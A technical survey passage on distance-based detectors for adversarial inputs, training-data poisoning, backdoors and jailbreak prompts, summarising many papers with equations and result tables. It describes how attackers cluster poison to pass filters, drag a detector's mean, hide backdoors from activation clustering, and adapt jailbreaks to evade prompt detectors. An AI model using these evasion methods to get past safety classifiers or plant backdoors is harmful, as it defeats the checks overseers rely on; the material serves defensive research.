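In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn it the most reward over time. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that see the world through images, such as a simulated car with a front camera. They assume an attacker who replaces the image before the agent sees it and who knows the true situation, the agent's decision rule and all its defences.

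Their definition of a realistic image is itself a distance threshold. Let $S^*$ be the set of states the agent could reach by some course of action. An image $s$ is realistic if

$$\min_{s' \in S^*} \|s' - s\|_2 \le \delta$$

This is a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ and every reachable state in the reference set. No one can list all those states, so Sun, Liu and colleagues used an autoencoder instead and treated low reconstruction error as a sign that the image was realistic.

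The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary driving or game play to produce a plausible next image from the previous ones. It steers the model towards images that lead the agent to choose an action that is bad in the true situation. In one example, a car approaches a crossing with pedestrians on it. One version of the attack removes the pedestrians from the image. The other shows the car a consistent but imaginary journey in which it has already passed the crossing. By contrast, a PGD attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 15/255 adds visible noise and leaves the pedestrians where they are.

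Sun, Liu and colleagues report that SHIFT cut the agents' total reward by more than half in various environments and broke every defence they knew of. They also report lower reconstruction errors than earlier attacks had. The lower errors are weaker evidence of stealth, because the attack uses the autoencoder to guide the images and so partly optimises the score later used to judge them. They assume, rather than show with a k-NN score, that detectors cannot distinguish images that meet their definition from real ones.

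These attacks don't fit the argument about generalisation errors. When the agent is shown a false image of an empty crossing and drives on, it has read the image correctly and chosen a sensible action for it, so it hasn't made an error that more accurate training would fix. A detector that compares single images with a reference set is unlikely to catch the attack, since a real empty crossing looks the same. A defender would do better to compare the image with data from another sensor. Comparing it with earlier images helps less, because SHIFT is designed to produce images consistent with them.

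### Realistic inputs far from the data

An entirely realistic input can still be an outlier. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 familiar objects, including school buses and fire engines, and showed the pictures to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. It recognised 83% of the pictures of objects in common poses, but when the positions and angles were random, it recognised the median object in only 3.09% of pictures.

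The errors also occurred with other networks and with real photographs. Poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled AlexNet and ResNet-50, two other ImageNet classifiers, more than 99% of the time for the median object. Alcorn and colleagues also collected 150 misclassified photographs from the internet and recreated the poses with their computer graphics models. The classifier also misclassified 98.3% of the recreations based on photographs that looked unlike typical ImageNet pictures.

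A school bus lying on its side is possible, but people rarely photograph one. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains mostly common poses, and a nearest-neighbour search of the training images supported this. They used the search to explain the errors, not as a detector. If they are right, a distance score might well flag many of these pictures, and realism would be a poor predictor of what passes a detector. A test would have to account for the renders' plain background, which is unusual in photographs and could raise the score for any pose.

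Rotating an object by about 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the classifier got right was typically enough to cause an error. A bus turned by 8 degrees is probably still close to the training pictures, so a distance detector would have more trouble with it than with an upside-down bus.

Adding unusual poses of the 30 objects to the training data reduced AlexNet's error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.7% to 6.7%, but the error rate on seven other objects was still 89.2%. A defender who adds such pictures to a reference set may likewise get fewer false alarms for those objects and little change for the rest. Flagging the rest isn't a full solution either because, as Alcorn and colleagues point out, a self-driving car has to respond sensibly to an overturned bus and can't just reject the image.

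Generated inputs can also be outliers because the generator is imperfect. Some of the generators that Stutz and colleagues trained produced misshapen letters. When they measured distance to the approximate manifold, the gap between real test images and on-manifold attacks depended on how good the generator was, and with a good one the two were hardly distinguishable. The diffusion attack on network traffic was also slightly detectable, with the density detector reaching an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67 on CICDDoS2019. An attacker could try to remove such traces by training a better generator or by adding the detector's score to the attack's objective, as feature-matching attacks do.

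## Filtering poisoned training data by distance and clustering

The attacks described so far tamper with the inputs to a finished model. An attacker who can contribute training data can tamper with the model itself. Many systems are exposed to this because they learn from product reviews, reported spam or pictures strangers post online. Some attackers want to raise the model's overall error rate, while others want it to misclassify one particular input. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign.

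Defenders often score every training example by distance, delete the most unusual ones and train on the rest. The intuition, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, is that a poisoned example that looks like the clean data shouldn't change the model much, so an attacker has to add examples that look different.

Training examples come with labels, so the defender can measure distance within each labelled class. But the defender usually has no separate reference set and has to compare the examples with one another, including the poisoned ones. The attacker can also add many examples and choose their positions jointly.

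### Distance to the class centre

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters for problems with two classes. The sphere filter keeps an example $x$ with label $y$ if it is close enough to the centre $\mu_y$ of its class:

$$\|x - \mu_y\|_2 \le r_y$$

The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class centres:

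$$|\langle x - \mu_y,\ \mu_y - \mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y$$

The slab is useful because, in high dimensions, a sphere lets an attacker move a point very far in a single direction. Suppose clean examples vary independently in $d$ directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. They then lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, so the sphere needs a radius of about that size to include them. An attacker can place a point that far away in one direction, which is 28 standard deviations for a 784-pixel picture. The slab limits how far the point can move along the line between the two centres.

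Instead of trying a few known attacks, Steinhardt and his colleagues looked for the worst attack that could pass both filters. If $F$ is the set of examples that pass, $\epsilon$ the number of poisoned examples as a share of the $n$ clean ones, and $L$ the total loss on the clean data, no attack can push the training loss above

$$\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

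The algorithm repeatedly finds the example with the highest loss among those that pass the filter, then adjusts the model to fit it slightly better. This gives an upper bound on the damage, and the examples it finds form an attack. The bound holds only approximately on new data, because it assumes that training and test loss are close and that the filter removes no important clean data.

They first gave the filters the true class centres, which the attacker couldn't influence. On MNIST-1-7 (telling handwritten 1s from 7s) and Dogfish (telling dogs from fish), no attack they tried raised a linear classifier's error above 4%, even with 30% poison. But on IMDB (telling positive film reviews from negative ones), 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant, and the class centres are close together, so many harmful points can pass the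 filters.

### Clusters of poisoned examples

Koh and colleagues then tested five filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class. Two were the sphere and slab filters, and a third removed examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The fourth, the loss filter, removed examples that a model trained on all the data fitted badly. The fifth removed examples far from the main directions of variation in the data. None of the earlier attacks they tested got past these filters.

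Their own attacks place the poisoned examples close together. If six examples are identical, each has a fifth-neighbour distance of zero, however far they are from everything else. On Enron, a spam data set with 4,137 training emails, an attacker limited to adding 3% can add 124 poisoned examples. Clustering also helps the examples evade the last two filters, because a model is more likely to fit an example that occurs many times, and a large cluster can become one of the main directions. It doesn't help against the sphere and the slab, so the attack treats those limits as constraints and searches for the most damaging position inside them.

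Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker can crowd poisoned examples together without making them less effective. Their theorem covers two linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, with two classes and a filter that accepts a fixed convex region for each class. If an attacker can produce some model with many different poisoned examples, they can produce the same model with copies of only two, one per class. The attacker can also add a little noise to each copy so that a defender can't remove them by deleting exact duplicates.

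These are the error rates with 3% poison. Except in the last row, they are the lowest that any of the filters achieved.

| Data | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | little change |
| MNIST, ten classes | 7.5% | 13.7% (loss filter) |

The sphere filter was essential, since without it an attacker could put poisoned points arbitrarily far away. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points. The neighbour filter did almost nothing to weaken the attacks.

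That result depends on the choice of $k = 5$. On Enron, the filter would need a $k$ above 124 to meet Gu and colleagues' condition for contaminated data. A $k$ that large would force the attacker to put poison near clean examples, but it might not help much, because the sphere and the slab also keep poison near the clean data, and the attack succeeded within those limits.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the training method. When the defender trained with a different loss or algorithm, the attacks still worked against every filter except the loss filter. The poisoned examples didn't have to look correctly labelled to a person, so they might not pass a manual check.

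*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences against a poisoning attack on malware detectors, including sphere and slab filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. None consistently stopped the attack, and in most cases it succeeded about as often as it did with no defence. The poisoned files were valid Windows programs whose features lay close to those of normal training samples.

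### Neighbours with a different label

Some poisoned examples look correctly labelled even to a person. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of an airplane as a frog. The attacker takes pictures of frogs, keeps their "frog" labels, and alters the pictures slightly so that their features lie close to the airplane's. This feature-collision attack uses the same feature matching as attacks on finished models, with the airplane as the guide. When the defender trains on these pictures, the decision boundary shifts so that they fall on the frog side, along with the nearby airplane.

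The poisoned frogs sit among airplanes, so their neighbours are labelled "airplane". Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use this to filter the training data in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For every training example, they find the $k$ nearest examples in the network's penultimate layer and drop the example if its label isn't the most common among those $k$.

With five poisoned frogs and $k = 10$, each poisoned frog has at most four others among its neighbours. If the other six neighbours are airplanes, the vote is six to four and the filter removes the frog. In general, a $k$ above twice the number of poisoned examples is enough if the rest of the neighbourhood belongs to the target's class. The defender doesn't need to know the exact number, because a larger $k$ also works until it starts to remove too much clean data.

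Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against feature collision and a convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisoned examples. They compared it with removing examples by their distance to the class centre and with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around each class.

| Filter | Feature collision: poison removed | Clean images removed | Convex polytope: poison removed | Clean images removed |
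|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance to class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

Deep k-NN stopped every attack in both tests. Peri and colleagues set $k$ to about the number of images per class, and they recommend one to two times that number. A smaller $k$ can miss a tight group of poisoned images, and a larger one brings in neighbours from other classes.

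The attacks in this test were not designed to evade the filter. An attacker who knew about it would need enough poisoned images to win the vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours. With $k = 5000$, as in the feature-collision test, that takes about 2,500 poisoned images in one neighbourhood, or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, whereas six are enough to defeat a fifth-neighbour distance. The attacker could also try to keep the poisoned images closer to their own class, if the attack still works from there.

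Poisoned examples win the vote much more easily when the target's class is small. Peri and colleagues found that the filter became less reliable when that class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others, and they fixed this by duplicating its images before filtering. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a stronger clean-label attack, found that most poisoned examples passed the filter when they outnumbered the target's class. The filter also worked less well when the target belonged to none of the training classes. In one test, it stopped the attack completely only when $k$ was above 150, and it then removed more than 70 examples, 45 of them clean.

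*Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) proves that computing the best possible poisoning of a nearest-neighbour classifier is NP-hard, even if the attacker targets one class and adds a single example. No known algorithm can therefore solve every case efficiently. This does little to reassure a defender who uses a filter, because the result is about classifiers that label by neighbour vote, and an attacker rarely needs the best attack. The same paper gives an exact algorithm for adding one example, which can take exponential time but finds better attacks as it runs, and a greedy method for adding any number. For attackers who change labels instead of adding examples, *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an approximation algorithm with a proven guarantee.

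### Activation clustering

Backdoor attacks typically use a trigger and false labels. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with sticky notes to the training data and labels them "speed limit". The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit sign. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the network gives genuine speed limit signs and poisoned stop signs the same label for different reasons, because it detects a speed limit sign in the first case and a stop sign plus a sticky note in the second. The two groups should therefore have different features.

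Their filter, activation clustering, has four steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Record the last hidden layer's output for each training example, and group the examples by label.
3. Compress each output to ten numbers with independent component analysis, since distances are less informative in very high dimensions.
4. Split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means.

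K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The first compares the clusters' sizes, because poison should form a small cluster and a clean class should split more evenly. The second uses the silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are well separated. The third takes the most computation. The defender retrains the network without the suspect cluster, uses the new network to classify the removed examples, and divides the number classified as their given label by the number classified as the most common other label. If the ratio is below 1, the cluster is probably poison.

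With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clustering separated clean from poisoned digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews in which the trigger was a signature at the end. It stayed above 99.8% when a class combined several digits or the poison came from several classes.

The retraining test also worked well, with ratios of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The tests that need less computation gave overlapping results for clean and poisoned classes. Two clean classes split 30/70, almost the same as a poisoned class that split 29/71. Two poisoned classes had silhouette scores of 0.09 and 0.10, below the highest clean score of 0.11.

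*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a much larger overlap in silhouette scores for backdoors that arise in ordinary training without an attacker. Many clean image sets scored higher than sets that included images with a trigger.

### Backdoors that don't form a cluster

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to evade their filter, but thought the question needed more work. Such an attacker doesn't know how the defender will train the network, so matching the network's features directly is difficult. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found an indirect way in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

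They begin with two explanations for the separation. A network may learn such a strong response to the trigger that it drowns out everything else in the picture. It may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that has little to do with its main task. Their attack makes both less likely by giving some triggered images their correct labels. If $y$ is an image's true class and $t$ the target class, the label is

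$$\begin{cases} t & \text{with probability } 1-\eta \\ y & \text{with probability } \eta \end{cases}$$

Suppose the attacker adds a trigger to 300 images and $\eta$ is one half. About 150 of them get the target label and the rest keep their own. A network that uses only the trigger can't fit both groups, so it has to use the rest of the image too. The features of the poisoned images therefore mix the trigger with the images' real content.

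The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts a faint or partial trigger in the training data and uses the full trigger when attacking the finished model. Different training images can contain different parts of the trigger, which spreads their features out further. Qi and colleagues report that their attacks bypassed the existing defences based on separation and still succeeded at a high rate, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

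Several later studies found no usable clusters either. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) reports that clean and backdoored sensor recordings didn't form distinct clusters. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found the same for one attack on speech models, though its evidence is a plot that heavily compresses the features. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.555, close to guessing, on a small language model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The attack had caused neural collapse, which drew triggered and clean inputs towards the same point, so k-means had no distinct groups to separate.

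Researchers now use Qi and colleagues' attack to test new defences. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) still assumes that backdoor features are separable from ordinary ones, but tests that assumption against this attack and a new variant. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses evidence from a second model, CLIP, as well as the suspect model. In a test that combined a similar adaptive strategy with another trigger, this defence missed many poisoned examples with weak triggers but caught most of those with strong ones.

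### Poisoning the reference set

If a filter computes its centres from untrusted data, an attacker can also move those centres. Suppose that the poisoned examples in a class number $p$ times the clean ones and all sit at one point. If the filter accepts anything within $r$ of the class average, the attacker can place them up to $(1+p)r$ from the true centre, which moves the average by up to $pr$ towards them. This hardly matters when $p = 0.03$, but when $p = 0.6$ the average can move by more than half the radius.

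Steinhardt and colleagues repeated their experiments with class centres computed from the poisoned data. With at most 5% poison, they could still certify that MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish were resilient. With 30% poison, error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and to 22% on Dogfish, whereas the filters with true centres had kept it to 4%. On MNIST-1-7, the attack put nearly all its poison at one point. This moved a class centre, which rotated the slab so that it accepted examples far outside the original limits.

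Detectors that keep learning after deployment give an attacker more time to poison the training data. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a detector that scores each input by its distance to the mean of past data, a method that defenders have used for network intrusions and sensor networks. If the detector adds every accepted input to its data, an attacker can submit inputs just close enough to pass, and each one pulls the mean towards the region the attacker wants to reach.

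For example, take a detector with 1,000 reference points and a threshold radius $r$. The attacker always submits a point at distance $r$ from the current mean, in the same direction. The first point moves the mean by $r/1001$, the second by $r/1002$, and so on. After $m$ points the mean has moved by

$$r\left(\frac{1}{1001} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000+m}\right) \approx r \ln\frac{1000+m}{1000}$$

The mean has moved by $r$ once the attacker has added about $m = (e-1) \times 1000$, or 1,720, points. An input that started at a distance of $2r$, twice the threshold, now passes. Moving the mean by another $r$ takes about 4,700 more points, because each point moves the mean less as the data set grows. If the detector keeps only 1,000 points and replaces one at random each time, each new point moves the mean by an average of $r/1000$, so every shift of $r$ takes about 1,000 points.

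Ordinary inputs slow the attack down by pulling the mean back. If a share $\nu$ of accepted inputs comes from the attacker and the rest average out at the original centre, the two effects balance when the mean has moved by

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

An attacker who supplies 5% of the inputs can therefore move the mean by only about 5% of the radius, if the detector keeps accepting ordinary inputs while the mean moves.

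A k-NN detector that adds accepted inputs to its reference set is much easier to mislead. With $k = 5$, the attacker submits five copies of an input that barely passes, then five copies of another input one threshold distance further out. The second five pass because the first five are close enough. Each step takes five inputs instead of a thousand or more, and ordinary inputs elsewhere don't undo it.

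### Filters with verified examples

A defender can prevent this by fitting the filter to clean data that the attacker can't change, as *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes. But a fixed filter can't follow real changes in ordinary data, and obtaining clean data can be difficult. According to *SAGE* (2026), defences that use verified examples need between 100 and 10,000 of them. One defence uses 10,000 CIFAR-10 images by default, which is 20% of the training set. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to about 0.7 as the clean set shrinks towards 250 images, or 0.5%.

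*SAGE* cites an earlier evaluation of five criteria for picking out clean CIFAR-10 images without verified data. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. *SAGE* also notes that filters of this kind tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison. It proposes using verified examples of both poisoned and clean data, since investigations of past attacks produce both and existing defences use only the clean examples.

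## Distance detection in language and multimodal models

Examples of past attacks also help in checking prompts, the questions and instructions people send to a language model. A classifier for ten kinds of photograph has a fairly narrow range of ordinary inputs, but a general-purpose language model gets questions about tax law, knitting patterns and broken code, in dozens of languages. No reference set covers them all, so a harmless prompt can be far from every stored example. A harmful prompt can also be a short, grammatical question that lies close to harmless questions on the same subject.

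The main threat is the jailbreak, an input designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Text jailbreaks usually have no perturbation budget, because nobody compares the prompt with an original. The attacker can write anything, so the earlier bounds on how far a small change can move an input are of little use.

Prompt detectors often measure distances between hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. They usually use the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which depends on the whole prompt. This lets the detector classify the prompt before the model starts to answer.

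### Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

The simplest approach is to store only harmless examples and flag whatever lies far from them. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested this on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The reference set was 414 harmless picture-question pairs from the visual question benchmark MM-Vet v2. The test set combined the rest of that benchmark with three collections of jailbreaks. A score based on the three nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.964, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.994.

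These excellent results may not hold more widely, because the harmless test questions came from the same benchmark as the reference set. The researchers then ran a harder test on JailDAM, an earlier detector that also learns only from harmless inputs. It flags inputs that its autoencoder reconstructs badly. When they added harmless questions from other fields, such as medical imaging, its precision (the share of flagged inputs that are malicious) fell from 0.949 to 0.569, while its detection rate only fell from 97.6% to 94.5%. Precision fell because JailDAM flagged many harmless questions simply because they were new to it.

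JailDAM's results also differ greatly between studies. In the 2025 comparison, it had AUROCs of 0.913 on the jailbreak collection MM-SafetyBench and 0.947 on another, JailbreakV-28K. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.612 and 0.598 on collections with the same names. Both studies used harmless questions from MM-Vet. A different choice of reference data could explain the gap.

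Detectors can also make the opposite error and flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" is innocent, but it shares vocabulary with requests a model should refuse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call such prompts pseudo-malicious. They set the thresholds of several detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested them on pseudo-malicious ones. SelfDefend, which asks another language model to judge the prompt, flagged 55% of them, and HSF, a small classifier that reads hidden states, flagged 32%.

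### Subtracting the distance to known attacks

A second reference set, made up of known malicious inputs, helps to separate the unfamiliar from the harmful. Write $r_k^{\text{ben}}(x)$ for the distance from an input to its $k$-th nearest benign example and $r_k^{\text{mal}}(x)$ for the distance to its $k$-th nearest malicious one. The k-nearest contrastive score in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* is the difference:

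$$s(x) = r_k^{\text{ben}}(x) - r_k^{\text{mal}}(x)$$

The study uses $k = 50$ and scales all feature vectors to unit length. A high score means the input is closer to known attacks than to benign inputs. A Mahalanobis version fits a Gaussian to each source of examples, takes the distance to the nearest benign Gaussian and subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious one.

In this example with made-up distances, the one-class detector flags inputs more than 0.7 from the benign examples, and the contrastive detector flags inputs that score above 0.

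| Input | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | One-class decision | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless question | 0.3 | 1.0 | Pass | −0.7 |
| Harmless question in a new field | 0.9 | 1.1 | Flag | −0.2 |
| Attack of a known type | 0.6 | 0.3 | Pass | 0.3 |
| Attack of a new type | 0.9 | 1.1 | Flag | −0.2 |

The contrastive score corrects both of the one-class detector's mistakes, but it misses the new type of attack, which the one-class detector caught. The new attack and the question in a new field have the same two distances, so no rule based on these distances can separate them.

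The difference is related to a standard statistical test. In $d$ dimensions, the density of examples around an input is roughly proportional to $1/r_k^d$. If the two reference sets are the same size, the logarithm of the ratio of malicious to benign density is therefore about

$$d\,\ln\frac{r_k^{\text{ben}}(x)}{r_k^{\text{mal}}(x)}$$

This is positive exactly when the contrastive score is positive, so a threshold of zero classifies an input by which kind of example is denser around it. At other thresholds, the difference and the ratio can rank inputs differently. When an input is far from both reference sets, both densities are close to zero, and their ratio is weak evidence of intent.

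Each of LLaVA's hidden states has about 4,000 numbers, too many for stable neighbour distances with a small sample, so a small network first reduces them to 256. The researchers trained this network on about 2,000 labelled examples to keep examples from the same data set together and to move the average benign example away from the average malicious one. The benign and malicious examples mostly came from different data sets, so part of the separation may reflect differences in style between them.

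The detectors were tested on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, two models that take pictures and text. The test set had equal numbers of benign and malicious inputs and included a family of attacks absent from training. The contrastive results are averages over 20 training runs, at the layer with the highest AUROC.

| Detector | Features from | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
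| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a malicious reference set | CLIP | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| k-nearest contrastive | LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Mahalanobis contrastive | LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| k-nearest contrastive | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| Mahalanobis contrastive | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

The first two rows show the effect of the malicious examples most clearly, because both detectors use the same features. The detection rate rose by almost 23 percentage points. The false-positive rate fell by less than 3 points, although the second set was added to reduce false alarms.

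False alarms remain a problem at these thresholds. If one prompt in 1,000 is malicious and a detector catches 94.1% of attacks but also flags 10.1% of harmless prompts, fewer than 1% of the prompts it flags will be malicious. The researchers point out that an operator can set a stricter threshold, and they argue from the high AUROC that the detector would still catch most attacks. That doesn't follow from the AUROC alone, because it averages over all thresholds. The k-nearest detector's false-positive rate on LLaVA also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the small training set.

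A reference set of malicious examples covers only attacks that resemble them. Both contrastive detectors failed on conversations that look harmless at first and become malicious over several turns when the reference data contained none. Adding 5 to 10 such conversations greatly improved detection, and the detectors remained reliable on the original data. This is encouraging for a defender who learns of a new attack quickly, but someone has to recognise the first few cases by other means.

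### Neighbour ranks from layer to layer

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose, also uses two reference sets but replaces distances with ranks. It stores 800 benign prompts and 800 plainly harmful requests, and needs no examples of jailbreaks. At each layer $\ell$, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt $x$. If $\rho_{\ell,j}(x)$ is the position in that list of the $j$-th nearest benign prompt, the layer's score is the average

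$$R_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \rho_{\ell,j}(x)$$

with $k = 10$. If the ten nearest stored prompts are all benign, their positions are 1 to 10 and the score is 5.5. If ten harmful requests are closer than any benign prompt, the ten nearest benign prompts occupy positions 11 to 20 at best, and the score is at least 15.5.

Ranks do not reflect how far away the neighbours are. A harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject may be far from all the stored prompts and still score 5.5 if the nearest ones are benign. In this respect MTK resembles the image detectors that check neighbours' labels.

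The scores from all the layers form a sequence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect a harmless prompt to stay close to benign prompts throughout. A jailbreak is usually a harmful request that the attacker has reworked, so at some layers its neighbours should be harmful. They found that jailbreaks moved back and forth between harmful and benign prompts and tended to drift towards the benign ones in the deeper layers. They suggest that this drift reflects the model's willingness to answer.

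MTK then fits an isolation forest to the sequences of benign prompts. This standard outlier detector splits the data at random and treats points isolated after few splits as unusual. MTK flags a prompt if its sequence is more unusual than a chosen share of the benign ones.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral. MTK's average AUROC on each model was between 0.923 and 0.953, and it had the best result of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. Its averages on two models that accept images were 0.940 and 0.924.

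The reference set noticeably affected these results. In a test on three of the attacks, the average AUROC was 0.838 with 200 prompts of each kind, 0.938 with 800 and 0.906 with 1,600. With prompts from other public sources, the AUROC averaged about 0.880 across the combinations tried. The default of 800 may therefore suit these tests better than it would suit new ones.

In the test with alarming words, MTK flagged only 2% of the pseudo-malicious prompts while catching 95% of jailbreaks. However, a quarter of its benign reference set was pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts. Adding such prompts to the training data of other detectors reduced their false alarms too, from 55% to 26% for SelfDefend, though they often caught fewer attacks as a result. So MTK seems to make better use of these examples, but the 2% figure applies to prompts similar to those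 in its reference set. MTK could flag more of the harmless prompts that sound alarming in some other way.

### Attackers who know the prompt detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who had full access to the model and the detector, and who adapted their prompts to each detector separately. The first four detectors in the table inspect a model's hidden states or gradients. All the thresholds were set for a target false-positive rate of about 5%.

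| Detector | Detection rate, Llama 2 | Detection rate, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% |

They multiply the attack's success rate by the share of prompts that MTK misses, and estimate that 17% of attempts on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna both worked and escaped detection. This assumes that an attack's chance of working doesn't depend on whether it escapes detection. If the prompts that escape are also the ones that work, the shares could be as high as 24% for Llama 2 and 15% for Vicuna.

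MTK did much better than the other detectors, but this doesn't show that it is hard to evade. One difficulty for attackers, according to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, is that ranks change only in jumps, so they can't be optimised directly. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors had the same property, and it looked much stronger until Sitawarin and Wagner found a better attack. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, warn that detecting non-adaptive attacks well doesn't imply robustness to adaptive ones, and cite earlier work in which attackers evaded Mahalanobis detectors on a language model's raw activations.

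### Using unfamiliarity to trigger an update

A defender can also use distance without treating it as evidence of harm. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe before they reach a larger model. It measures whether a prompt is familiar with a separate score, the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt's features to the nearer of two means, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe ones, with a shared covariance matrix. The features are an average over the prompt's tokens in the second-to-last layer.

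A typical unsafe prompt scores low because it is close to the unsafe mean, so the classifier has to classify it. A high score means the prompt is unlike both classes. The system then updates the classifier with that prompt, changing only a small number of added parameters.

Yang, Fu and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' scores. They tested it on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. The detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. That works out to about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, compared with 1% of the training prompts. A higher rate on the test prompts is to be expected when the defender sets the threshold on the same data used to fit the detector.

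The classifier reached its best detection rate on a new type of attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier updated in the same way. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary prompts, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85%.

The test provides less evidence about harmless prompts that are unfamiliar. The 954 ordinary prompts came from the same source as the training data, which consisted of prompts shorter than 100 characters. Several of the ten attacks changed the language or format of the request, and others embedded it in much longer text. A harmless prompt that is long or in another language might score as high as these attacks.

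Such a prompt matters more here than an ordinary false alarm because it triggers an update. In the update experiments, Yang, Fu and colleagues used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. A deployed system that labelled every unfamiliar prompt unsafe would learn to block harmless ones, and an attacker could speed this up by submitting many harmless but unfamiliar prompts. Someone would need to check the labels before the system used them for an update.

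### Geometric scores for pictures with text

An attacker can make more invisible changes to a picture than to text. *GeoDetect* applies k-NN distance, local intrinsic dimensionality, kernel density and Mahalanobis distance to vision-language models, which embed pictures and text so that matching pairs lie close together. Its k-NN score is the average distance from an input's embedding to the ten nearest embeddings in a random batch of clean examples.

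The tests used two versions of CLIP, which encode pictures and text separately, and ALBEF and TCL, which also have a third encoder that combines the two. The attacks changed each colour value of the picture by at most 8/255, and in some cases also changed one word of the text.

*GeoDetect* tested the k-NN score on image-text retrieval, finding the picture that matches a caption or the caption that matches a picture. The table gives AUROCs on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, for attacks on the picture alone. In the last column, the attacker also tried to lower the k-NN score, but used a different batch of clean examples from the defender's.

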